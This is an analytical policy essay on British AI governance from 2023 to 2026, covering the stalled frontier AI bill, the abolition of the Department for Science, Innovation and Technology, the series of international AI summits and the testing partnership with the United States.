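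Smith seems to be describing the most that ministers could do with the clause, and Miller what it would do in a typical case. Which of them is right will depend largely on the secondary legislation. Either way, the clause reaches AI developers through the essential services that use their models, so it would be awkward to use on a dangerous model that a company had not yet released. Kyle's testing law was meant for that situation. Burnham accepted that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

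### Three proposals for a law

Pressure from outside the government for a proper AI bill grew during the autumn, but its supporters wanted different things. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, asked for comprehensive legislation with duties that increased with a system's risk. The Labour government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing specialist regulators, which had been the Conservative policy in 2023.

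The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a more detailed plan, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The committee said Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI and listed ten gaps. For example, the government had no legal right to test models and no power to halt a release, incident reporting was not compulsory, and whistleblowers had too little protection. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including Byrne, belong to the governing party.

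The committee wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session and a new regulator to enforce it, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator would be able to make developers submit to independent checks, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit a model's release. The AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence but would not enforce anything. This division would suit the institute because its staff depend on companies being open with them, and a company may be less frank with a tester who can also shut down its product.

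Alex Sobel, another Labour MP, went further with a bill to prohibit the development and use of superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence by its ability to cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom, and would let the government restrict systems that might lead to it. It is a private member's bill, and these rarely become law without government support. Mondaq expected it to go little further than its first full debate, the second reading scheduled for 13 November.

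On 30 November Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other Commons committees. When asked about an AI bill, he said that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter. He hoped to get G20 leaders to agree to the principles in November 2027. In early December there was still no timetable for a British bill.

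### The case against legislating, and the replies to it

The strongest practical objection to a British law is that American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. The business committee accepts this, though it still wants a law. A British regulator also could not recall an open model once people had downloaded it. The government made a similar argument when it rejected an emergency "kill switch" for AI. According to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, a spokesman said that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it abroad.

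This is a good argument against relying on a power to stop models. It is a weaker argument against requiring companies to report incidents or share test results, because a company that wants British customers can easily send a report to the British government, wherever it is based. Britain would benefit from hearing promptly about an accident in California even if it could not stop it.

Another objection is that companies might keep their best models out of Britain. Smith cites a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, which has an AI law. If access to the latest models helps British firms find security flaws in their software before attackers do, even a short delay could leave them more exposed to attack.

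But most of that gap exists without any British AI law. If Britain copied the EU's rules and ended up with the EU's figure, another four releases in every hundred would be delayed, and some of the EU's delays may have more to do with its privacy and competition laws than with the AI Act. A narrow British law might delay fewer releases. These figures aren't enough to judge whether such a law would be worth the delays, because they count a week's delay the same as a year's.

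Forcing companies to share their models could also spoil an arrangement that mostly works. Narayan told Reuters in August that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. A company that shares its models willingly may explain how they work and fix what the testers find, whereas one under legal orders may hand over only what the law requires. The business committee responds that goodwill does not guarantee access to the next model, or any action when the government's testers and the company disagree about whether a model is safe.

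Events in 2026 support both sides of this argument. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration at one point blocked testers outside the United States from seeing new American models, and that the institute had regained access by October. This showed how easily Britain could lose voluntary access. Yet a British Act could not have overruled the American government. A company facing conflicting demands would probably have obeyed the American government and, if necessary, delayed selling its model in Britain. At most, a law might have given British ministers something to bargain with.

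Burnham argues that an international agreement should come before a British law. Companies that operate in many countries would rather follow one set of rules, and Britain could waste effort on a law that it then had to rewrite to match the agreement. But if he waits for the G20 summit in November 2027, he will have less than two years to draft a bill and get it through both Houses before the next general election, due by August 2029, even if the summit succeeds. He has also said that governments may have to act before the summit because the technology is moving so fast. Australia has a smaller economy than Britain and the same problem with foreign developers, but it did not wait for an agreement. On 10 November it announced plans for compulsory safety rules for frontier companies, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

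Even the companies may be less of an obstacle than they once were. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that some people in the AI industry, worried by the speed of progress, had told him intervention was needed, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. But people who ask for intervention may still oppose a particular law, and a company can find it convenient to support international rules that are years away.

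The case against a broad law or a ban seems stronger than the case against a narrow law. A law that made companies report serious incidents and give the institute access to models before releasing them in Britain would require little beyond what they say they already do. It would not make Britain safe from models developed abroad, but it would make it harder for a company or a future prime minister to end the present arrangements quietly.

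### Why the bill never came

The usual explanation is pressure from Washington. When the bill slipped in February 2025, Labour sources told reporters that ministers wanted to stay aligned with Donald Trump's new administration. Britain was also hoping for a trade deal with the US. Trump has remained hostile to international rules. In September 2026 he wrote that the only "guardrails" AI needed were a strong and smart president, as quoted in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Britain also had good reason not to annoy the US government because it could cut off Britain's AI testers.

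The draft bill was already late when Trump took office on 20 January 2025. His election the previous November may have made ministers hesitate, though Kyle still promised legislation at around the same time. The Trump administration probably helped turn a short delay into a long one, but it is a less convincing explanation for the initial delay.

From the start, Labour wanted economic growth and wanted Britain to be Europe's leading destination for AI investment. A law aimed at the biggest investors did not fit easily with those aims. The wish for growth affected every decision a little, so it is hard to point to one that it caused. The business committee argues that growth is a reason to legislate, since people will not use AI that they do not trust. It calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but this figure does not show how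 much of that gain depends on a safety law.

The copyright dispute did more identifiable damage to the frontier AI bill. In the first half of 2025 the Lords repeatedly sent back the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about other things, because peers wanted more protection for writers and artists whose work companies used to train AI models. Around the time that dispute ended, Kyle decided to put copyright and safety into one bill. A fairly narrow measure on testing therefore had to wait for ministers to settle an argument between the creative industries and the technology companies, which they had not done when the session ended.

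Lack of parliamentary time is a poor explanation. The session lasted almost two years, and the government made time for the data bill and the start of the cyber-security bill. In October 2026, an amendment was tabled only a week after Narayan said he was considering AI measures. A full bill takes much longer than a clause, but the speed suggests that Parliament's timetable had not been holding ministers back.

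Changes of minister probably mattered less than they appear to. Kyle, Liz Kendall and Narayan held the AI brief in turn within about two years, and each newcomer could have restarted the policy. But Narayan already knew the subject from being a junior minister before Burnham promoted him. And Kyle, who had promised the most, postponed the bill to a later session three months before Starmer moved him to another job.

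## The abolition of the technology department in July 2026

Ten months after Starmer moved Kyle out of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), Burnham closed the department. Sunak had created it in February 2023 as part of a plan to make Britain a "science and technology superpower" by 2030, according to Dunlop's comment piece for the Institute for Government, *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*. The National Audit Office's *Department for Science departmental overview 2022-23* (2023) lists its predecessors as the business and energy department, the culture and digital policy department, and the Cabinet Office. In July 2024 Starmer added the teams that ran the government's digital services, which also came from the Cabinet Office, according to Civil Service World. PublicTechnology's *One in four DSIT staffers now based outside London* (2024)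 puts the core department's staff at 2,235 by that November.

Burnham announced the closure on 20 July 2026, his first day as prime minister. Most of the science and research work went to the business department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The culture department took most of the digital work, while AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office. Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce inside a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines 10 Downing Street with the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve the prime minister and cabinet. The table below draws mainly on the official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, and on an internal list, confirmed by DSIT, in Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?*

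| Work | Where it went |
|---|---|
| AI strategy, the use of AI in the civil service and the AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office |
| AI Taskforce (new) | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| Research funding, the UK Space Agency and the Intellectual Property Office | Business |
| Chief scientific adviser and national technology adviser | Business |
| Sovereign AI Fund (£500 million to invest in British AI firms) | Business, with the Cabinet Office sharing oversight |
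| Government Digital Service, including the Incubator for AI | Culture |
| Cyber security, telecoms and online safety | Culture |
| Data protection regulator | Culture |

AI policy was therefore split between the business department, the culture department and the Cabinet Office. Ball reported that Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of the Government Digital Service, had pointed out that the business department would also deal with AI adoption and emerging technologies. The culture department has the Incubator for AI, which develops AI for use in government. A bill covering both copyright and AI safety, like the one Kyle had wanted, would now involve the business department, which has the Intellectual Property Office, the culture department, which speaks for writers and musicians, and the Cabinet Office, which has the safety experts.

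### A minister in cabinet without a department

Kanishka Narayan was the only DSIT minister to survive the change of prime minister, according to The Entrepreneurs Network's *Burnham's First Cabinet*. His joint post is split between two departments, each run by a more senior minister. *Ministerial appointments July 2026* (2026) lists Louise Haigh as the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office and Jonathan Reynolds as business secretary. As technology secretary, Liz Kendall could settle a disagreement between her AI and digital teams herself, but Narayan has to persuade Haigh or Reynolds, as well as Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, if the matter involves the Government Digital Service.

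ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reported that some industry figures welcomed the appointment. Mark Boost, who runs the cloud computing firm Civo, expected a minister with direct access to cabinet decisions to have "real leverage" over other departments. Raconteur called it the highest seat AI had ever held in British government. That is true of ministers who work only on AI, but Donelan, Kyle and Kendall were all responsible for AI as full members of the cabinet, with a department's budget and officials. Like Narayan, Lord Vallance can take AI matters to Burnham, because he chairs the AI Taskforce.

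### Why Burnham closed it

Baroness Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, gave the official explanation. She said that technology and innovation should not be treated as a separate sector because they were the basis of all future industry, culture and public services. But she said that AI advances on this scale needed a "whole-of-government approach from the centre". The government was thus spreading technology policy across departments because it affected everything, and centralising AI for much the same reason. These decisions can be reconciled if different tasks suit different parts of government. A department that works with manufacturers may well be a good place to manage research grants, while a prime minister needs quick advice if an AI system attacks a hospital. But the government's statements did not go through the tasks one by one.

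Other reasons for closing DSIT concerned its performance. *Burnham's plan to scrap DSIT sparks tech industry revolt* (Ingham, 2026) quotes a Labour source who told the *Financial Times* that the department had "not been firing on all cylinders". Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, listed low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress in important areas among its failings. Even Dunlop, who opposed the closure, accepted that DSIT had at first struggled to influence other departments.

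Unnamed people quoted in City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* said the idea came from inside the Cabinet Office. Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, told the paper that civil servants there had resented losing their digital teams in 2024. But resentment can't explain the whole plan, because Burnham sent those teams to the culture department instead of returning them to the Cabinet Office. Ball describes the culture department as traditionally having little political clout.

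### The objections

Technology companies objected before Burnham had confirmed the plan. The heads of techUK and Startup Coalition, which represents young technology firms, wrote to him that DSIT gave them a "single front door" to government and a champion in cabinet. Matt Clifford, Starmer's former AI adviser, called the idea "a big mistake" because he thought it would tie up the most senior science and technology officials at a critical moment. Ian Hogarth, the AI Security Institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random.

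These critics knew the department well, but some also stood to lose from its abolition. A lobby group would rather deal with one sympathetic minister than three busy ones. Clifford and Hogarth's complaint is harder to dismiss because it concerns officials' time, which any reorganisation uses up even if the new structure is better.

On 21 July a Cabinet Office minister, Baroness Anderson, answered an urgent question in the Lords. One peer called the reorganisation a "phenomenal waste of time" and another said that 12 months was "an eternity in AI". Anderson replied that science and technology should not be seen as "an isolated issue". Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, saw some merit in that idea. But she worried that the three departments receiving the work might lack the capacity to give it enough attention (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing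 DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*).

In *Burnham is right to create an Office of the Prime Minister*, the Institute for Government's executive director, Thomas, welcomed the new office, which a commission set up by the institute had recommended in 2024. Dunlop, a colleague at the institute, thought closing DSIT was a mistake because the department could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's own digital plans. She also doubted that moving AI to the centre of government would speed up its use in public services, since the Government Digital Service had found it hard to change other departments from the Cabinet Office.

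A month before Burnham took office, Pope and Keenan described the Cabinet Office as "bloated and unfocused" in *Andy Burnham must sort out the centre of government on day one*. They also said it had lost credibility with the rest of the civil service. The benefit of moving the AI Security Institute there therefore depends on whether Burnham's reform of the Cabinet Office works.

### What reorganising a department costs

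Two Institute for Government figures that circulated in July measure different costs. Raconteur quoted an upfront cost of at least £15 million for each new department. Dunlop, citing a 2019 study by the institute, wrote that the cost can reach hundreds of millions of pounds. Her figure includes new computer systems, aligning civil servants' salaries, and the work lost while staff are being moved. Aligning salaries usually means raising the lower ones, which adds to the government's costs every year.

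If each of the 2,235 people in DSIT's core department cost roughly £80,000 a year, including pension and office space, a month in which none of them did any useful work would cost about £15 million, as much as the upfront estimate. The whole department would have to stand idle for 13 months before lost work alone cost £200 million. DSIT had grown since that headcount and the calculation leaves out pay rises, but "hundreds of millions" still looks more like the cost of a larger or much worse merger. The upfront estimate doesn't quite fit either, because the departments that took over DSIT's work already existed.

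DSIT was created in February 2023, but a note to its published staff data says that people from the culture department would join its payroll only in spring 2024. Onwurah's committee found that moving digital teams into DSIT in July 2024 had delayed their work and, together with changing priorities, had "hamstrung" the government's digital plan. DSIT was still absorbing other organisations in its last year. It took in a cyber-security team in June 2025 and a broadband agency that November, according to its annual report, and the UK Space Agency was due to follow on 1 April 2026. Burnham closed the department less than four months later.

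DSIT's short life was not unusual for a department of this kind. An earlier department for innovation and universities lasted from 2007 to 2009, when the business department absorbed it, according to Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s demise need not be a disaster*. The article argues that government mergers take years to settle down, so both departments closed around the time the upheaval might have started to bring benefits.

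Less is known about the effect on staff. Laura Gilbert, a former head of data science in the prime minister's office, told Onwurah's committee in September that reorganisations demoralise technology teams, especially when nobody explains them, and that the best people find new jobs fastest. This account comes from CNews, a Russian technology site that summarised *The Register*'s report of the hearing. Her point is plausible for the AI Security Institute, whose researchers could earn far more at an AI company, but neither she nor Hogarth was reported as saying how many people had left because of the closure.

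### July to December 2026

The disruption the critics predicted happened over the summer. One digital consultant told Ball that he did not expect to get work done with the government before September or October. *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reported that, as of 6 August, ministers had still not confirmed which teams would go where or announced their own responsibilities. Onwurah asked for answers by 21 August. Haigh, Reynolds and Nandy sent the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a joint reply dated 8 September, seven weeks after the closure.

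Some of the confusion was temporary. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* noted that it was unclear at first who would be responsible for the data protection regulator. On 30 September the culture department (DCMS) announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* that a new Information Commission had taken over the regulator's work. In December the department launched a programme to combine the government's purchases of cloud computing, which total about £1 billion a year.

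Digital government still lacked a clear leader in the autumn. In October Onwurah's committee, by then renamed the Science and Technology Committee, complained in *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* that ministers had not engaged with its proposal for a chief digital officer at the top rank of the civil service. The committee had made the proposal in June, before DSIT closed, so the closure did not create the problem. But Onwurah said the closure had made the question of who was in charge more pressing.

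Work on AI safety seems to have suffered less. The frontier AI bill had stalled under Starmer, long before DSIT closed. The cyber-security bill was a harder test of the new structure, because responsibility for cyber security had moved to the culture department, where Narayan has no post. The government still tabled its amendment on AI incidents quickly. The AI Security Institute also kept testing models, and by October these included Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

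Burnham's interest in AI probably helped the institute more than its move to the Cabinet Office did. Supporters of the move could also point to the institute's access to him, since its directors wrote to him directly in November and Downing Street published their letter the next day. But Hogarth had reported directly to Sunak, and Jade Leung had advised Starmer, while their organisation was part of DSIT.

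The institute also lost part of that connection. Leung gave up her full-time jobs as Burnham's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer at the end of September because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She stayed on as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the reorganisation caused this. Her change of role left Burnham without a full-time AI adviser two months after he had moved AI policy closer to his office, with a replacement promised only "in due course".

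Burnham could have moved the institute into the Cabinet Office and kept the rest of DSIT as it was. That would have given him the same access to the institute's advice without moving thousands of other officials. It would also have kept a secretary of state in cabinet whose main job was technology. The institute may need such a minister if a later prime minister is less interested in AI.

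## The Bletchley summit and the summits that followed

A prime minister can reorganise Whitehall alone, but cannot hold an international summit unless other governments attend, or sustain a series of summits unless some of them host. Sunak announced the first AI Safety Summit in June 2023, on the day he met President Joe Biden at the White House, according to the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. Other governments have since hosted three more summits, each with a slightly different focus.

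| Summit | Title | Main government text | Who backed it | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Host |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement | 10 countries and the EU; 27 nations | Co-host, signed both |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 signatories | Refused |
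| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration | 89 countries and the EU | Endorsed |

### Why Sunak wanted a summit

Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, explained its timing to MPs a week after it ended. GPT-4, which then ran the paid version of ChatGPT, had reportedly cost OpenAI about $60 million to train. He expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. More spending generally produced a more capable model, but nobody could predict what it would be able to do, and almost anyone would be able to use it. Clifford called this "the calm before the storm" in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Sunak wanted governments to agree on the risks before the new models arrived.

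Sunak also had domestic reasons for holding the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) complained that AI companies were "marking their own homework" on safety, but said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He also expected a reputation for safe AI to bring jobs and investment. A summit let him act on the risks without a law that might deter investors. Clifford later said in a ChinaTalk interview, *Matt Clifford*, that Sunak thought there was little time to act and that Britain was small and nimble enough to act in time.

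### The invitation to China

Ministers at first described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries" (Asian Lite, 2023, republishing a *Financial Times* report). On 19 September the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that Britain had invited China (Hughes, 2023, *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row*). Clifford says the government decided early on that an international discussion of AI without China would not be credible. Either ministers changed their minds over the summer or they kept quiet about China at first.

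Many of the objections to inviting China came from Sunak's own party. Liz Truss, his predecessor, asked him to cancel the invitation and said no reasonable person expected China to keep to anything agreed at such a meeting. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said the policy "smells of appeasement". But *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) also quotes a Conservative MP who wanted a tougher line on China but welcomed the invitation, arguing that shutting China out before the conversation had started would achieve nothing. Sunak replied that a serious strategy had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* credits him for the decision but presumes he got American consent first.

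Clifford travelled to Beijing before the summit and found the Chinese more willing to talk than he had expected. Researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI listed much the same dangers as Western safety researchers did, including AI systems that copy and improve themselves.

The second day had two meetings. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired one for ministers from all the countries, including China, which earlier press reports had said would miss that day. Sunak chaired the other, on testing models, for the G7 and a few other friendly governments. Clifford told MPs that the reason for leaving China out of the testing session was jurisdiction, since Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad and Western ones did not serve customers in China. That reasoning doesn't cover open models, which cross borders easily.

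Clifford described the result as a "thin" global agreement with a "thick" Western one inside it. He thought the global agreement had depended on good timing. In late 2023 American export controls on advanced chips had left China feeling behind and ready to talk, but its confidence was returning within months. He was not sure that Britain could still have got even the thin agreement the following May.

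### What governments and companies agreed

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, published by the UK government in 2023, warns that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether people misuse it or lose control of it. It names cyber-security and biotechnology as particular concerns. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop their own policies for them, while "recognising our approaches may differ". A government could therefore sign without changing any of its laws. Agreement was still not guaranteed, because the countries had disagreed even about what frontier AI was. New Zealand joined in October 2024, three months after Sunak left office.

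The testing session produced a statement by ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before release. The published text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is looser. It says the participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, which "should be conducted before and after" release. It also says governments have a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", which for most frontier models means the United States. Britain could expect to see the results under a plan to share them with countries where a model would be used, but only when sharing was safe and appropriate.

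Sunak's other proposal was a scientific report inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Each country would nominate experts, preferably academics without large commercial interests, and a small secretariat in Donelan's department would draft it. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced that Yoshua Bengio would chair the report. It would summarise existing research and make no recommendations, so a government could support it without accepting any policy.

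### The criticisms of Bletchley

A week before the summit, the Institute for Government reported complaints about its "narrow cast list" and "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, made a similar point in London when she called for action on "the full spectrum" of AI's risks, according to Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*.

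Clifford rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks because he expected the powerful models within a year. He also pointed out that the summit had discussed AI's effects on society. The AI Safety Institute had shown delegates a model that gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class. The declaration mentions bias, fairness and privacy, so the organisers had not ignored present harms. But the work it sets out for governments is about frontier risks, and the critics were right that governments would concentrate on those. That focus may not have been a fault, because it would have been much harder to get 28 countries to sign within a few months if the declaration had included a plan for every harm AI might do.

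Critics also thought the companies had too much influence and campaign groups too little. Emran Mian, the official in charge of digital technology at DSIT, told MPs that the press had exaggerated this split and that the government had published a list of the civil society groups that attended. However, only governments and companies appear in the testing statement, and the companies were also negotiating the terms on which the institute would examine their models. But no law gave Sunak access to those models, so he could hardly have tested them without the companies' agreement.

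Nothing agreed at Bletchley was binding. Clifford accepted that a company could "walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed the companies had signed in good faith. Binding rules were never one of the summit's aims, and the United States and China would probably not have accepted any. Jordan Schneider, who presents ChinaTalk, suggested to Clifford that Bletchley had been the easy part, because governments only had to agree that a new technology was important. Clifford thought that was fair. Setting limits on the technology was left to later summits.

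The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* assessed the summit favourably, but doubted that Britain could expect to be "humoured again". The Blavatnik School judged the summit much better than nothing.

### Seoul and the companies' promises

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sunak called a general election on the second day, and the ministers who had arranged Britain's part in the summit were out of office six weeks later.

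The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists leaders from the same governments that attended Sunak's testing session, and China is not among them. The summit's title no longer included "safety", and the governments put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety as goals. Safety was still a large part of the summit's work. Ministers from 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, the points at which a model would be too dangerous without extra safeguards, for example because it could help someone make a chemical weapon. The UK government called this a first in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The summit also led to a network of national AI safety institutes. But the Paris statement nine months later contained no shared thresholds.

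The companies promised more than the governments did. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to set its own thresholds for severe risk, to publish a framework explaining them before the Paris summit, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Bengio welcomed the commitments but told Tech Monitor (2024) that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

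Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their models to the institute before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Judging by the access that Kanishka Narayan claimed in August 2026, the developers have since largely kept their promise, apart from the interruption that the Trump administration caused.

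The Seoul promises are harder to judge. The largest American signatories have published the frameworks they promised, but outsiders can't easily check the promise to hold back dangerous models. Each company chooses its threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it, and may later relax its framework while still claiming to follow it.

### Britain's refusal in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron's summit in February 2025 focused more on using AI than on controlling it. The statement he asked governments to sign called for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical, safe and sustainable, and for poorer countries to have more access to it. The summit was the first in the series to discuss how much energy AI uses. France, China, India, Japan, Canada and Australia signed the statement, but Britain and the United States did not.

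Downing Street said it agreed with much of the statement, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. A spokesman added that Britain would only sign what was in its national interest. It did sign two other documents in Paris, on sustainability and cyber-security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was difficult to tell what in the text the government disagreed with. When a peer asked about the refusal five months later, Twycross (2025), a minister in the culture department, gave the same two reasons in almost the same words.

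Many people concluded that Starmer had followed Donald Trump. Britain confirmed that it would not sign the Paris summit declaration soon after JD Vance had used his speech there to attack "excessive regulation" and warn against partnerships with authoritarian states. Downing Street said the decision "isn't about the US". According to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, Starmer's spokesman also said he was "not aware of the US reasons or position", although Vance had just set them out in his speech.

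According to the Law Gazette, the two governments refused for apparently opposite reasons. Britain found the statement too vague, while the Trump administration disliked the whole idea of precautionary regulation. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* attributed Britain's refusal partly to alignment with the United States and partly to preferences Britain already had.

The official explanation has some support. Three days after the refusal, Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute and gave it more security work, so ministers evidently cared about security. But the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain wrote, was not clear about global governance either. A year after Paris, Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which contained no concrete commitments. If Britain had really refused to sign in 2025 because the text was vague, it should have refused again in 2026.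 One obvious difference is that the United States signed the New Delhi Declaration.

That comparison isn't conclusive, since the New Delhi text was different and had a section on secure and trusted AI. Still, governments with mild objections to a non-binding statement usually sign it. Trump was imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium that same week, and the BBC reported that Britain was trying to stay on good terms with him. Britain's doubts about the text were probably genuine, but they seem unlikely to be the only reason it didn't sign a statement that most of its allies signed.

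Commentators disagreed about how this affected Britain's reputation. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said the government risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on safe AI. Pinsent Masons thought some people would see an unexplained refusal as weakening Britain's claim to lead on trustworthy AI, but suspected it was more a signal to markets and trade partners than a big change of policy. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the decision because it kept open the chance of working closely with American partners.

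Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement appears to have done little practical damage. Before Paris, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) had credited Britain with creating the model for other countries' safety institutes and with funding the first scientific report, and neither depended on the statement. The refusal may matter more now that Burnham is asking other leaders to sign an AI agreement of his own. Leaders who don't want to sign can give the reason Britain gave in Paris, that the text lacks practical clarity.

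### New Delhi and the next summit

India's AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, attracted hundreds of thousands of people and was the first in the series held in a developing country. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes it as a decisive shift in focus from AI's hazards to spreading its benefits. The New Delhi Declaration has seven sections, or "chakras", on subjects such as skills, science, economic growth and access to AI. One covers trustworthy and energy-efficient systems.

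Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) put the first count of signatories at 86 countries and two international organisations. Within days the total rose to 89 countries and the EU, including China and every member of the G7, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* (2026). Three times as many countries signed as at Bletchley, but they agreed to less about the dangers of frontier AI.

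Companies made new voluntary promises at the India summit too. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called them "a pair of safety commitments", but they were mainly about sharing data on how people use AI and testing how well models work in more languages. This information is useful, particularly in India, but it has little to do with whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

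Bengio's report kept its original subject throughout. He published an interim version before Seoul and full editions before Paris and New Delhi, under the title *International AI Safety Report*. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2024 that the United Nations was planning a scientific panel that would build on the report.

Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Burnham is instead taking his own proposal to the G20 summit, which Britain will host in Manchester that November.

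### Why safety slipped down the agenda

The hosts' own priorities explain most of the change. In November 2023 Clifford told MPs that South Korea and France had agreed to host AI safety summits, but that the content would be "for the hosts". South Korea broadened the agenda while Sunak and Biden were both still in office. France had settled on the name "AI Action Summit" before Trump won the November 2024 election. It had a promising AI company, Mistral, and wanted more investment. India wanted AI to reach more people. Even at Bletchley, countries without large AI companies had asked how they would benefit, so a summit in one of those countries was always likely to spend less time on the dangers of models built elsewhere.

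Trump's return affected what the summits could agree. At the time of Bletchley, Harris was setting up an American safety institute alongside Britain's. Fifteen months later, Vance told the Paris summit that growth should come before safety. No host could expect the United States to sign a text that pointed towards regulation, and the Americans were pursuing other kinds of cooperation. In New Delhi, for example, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains that Britain had already joined. But a different American president would probably not have brought back the Bletchley agenda, since Harris had wanted a wider one.

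The change of government in London seems to have mattered least to the agenda. Sunak had spent what Mian called "a massive amount of time" on his summit, whereas Starmer did not attend the Paris summit and sent Kyle. A more committed prime minister might have argued harder for safety, but Macron would still have been the host. It is also unclear whether Sunak would have signed in Paris, because he would have faced the same Trump administration.

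Sunak ensured the summits would continue without him by handing them to other countries, but he also gave up control of their agenda. Britain kept more control over the scientific report by funding it and providing its secretariat, and the report was still about safety three years later.

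## The alliance with the United States

Nearly all the companies whose models worry British ministers are American, so persuading the US government could achieve more than passing a British law. Sunak, Starmer and Burnham each made an agreement on AI with the United States. These agreements have given Britain information and joint work with American testers, but no say over American rules. Starmer's agreement made cooperation on AI depend on progress in trade talks.

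### The testing partnership of April 2024

The two governments signed their first agreement, a memorandum of understanding, on 1 April 2024, five months after both had announced AI safety institutes. Such a memorandum records what governments intend to do, usually without creating legal duties. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a common approach to testing, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, do research together and look into exchanging staff. They would also share information as far as national laws and their contracts allowed, so a company could let one institute test its model on condition that the other never saw the results.

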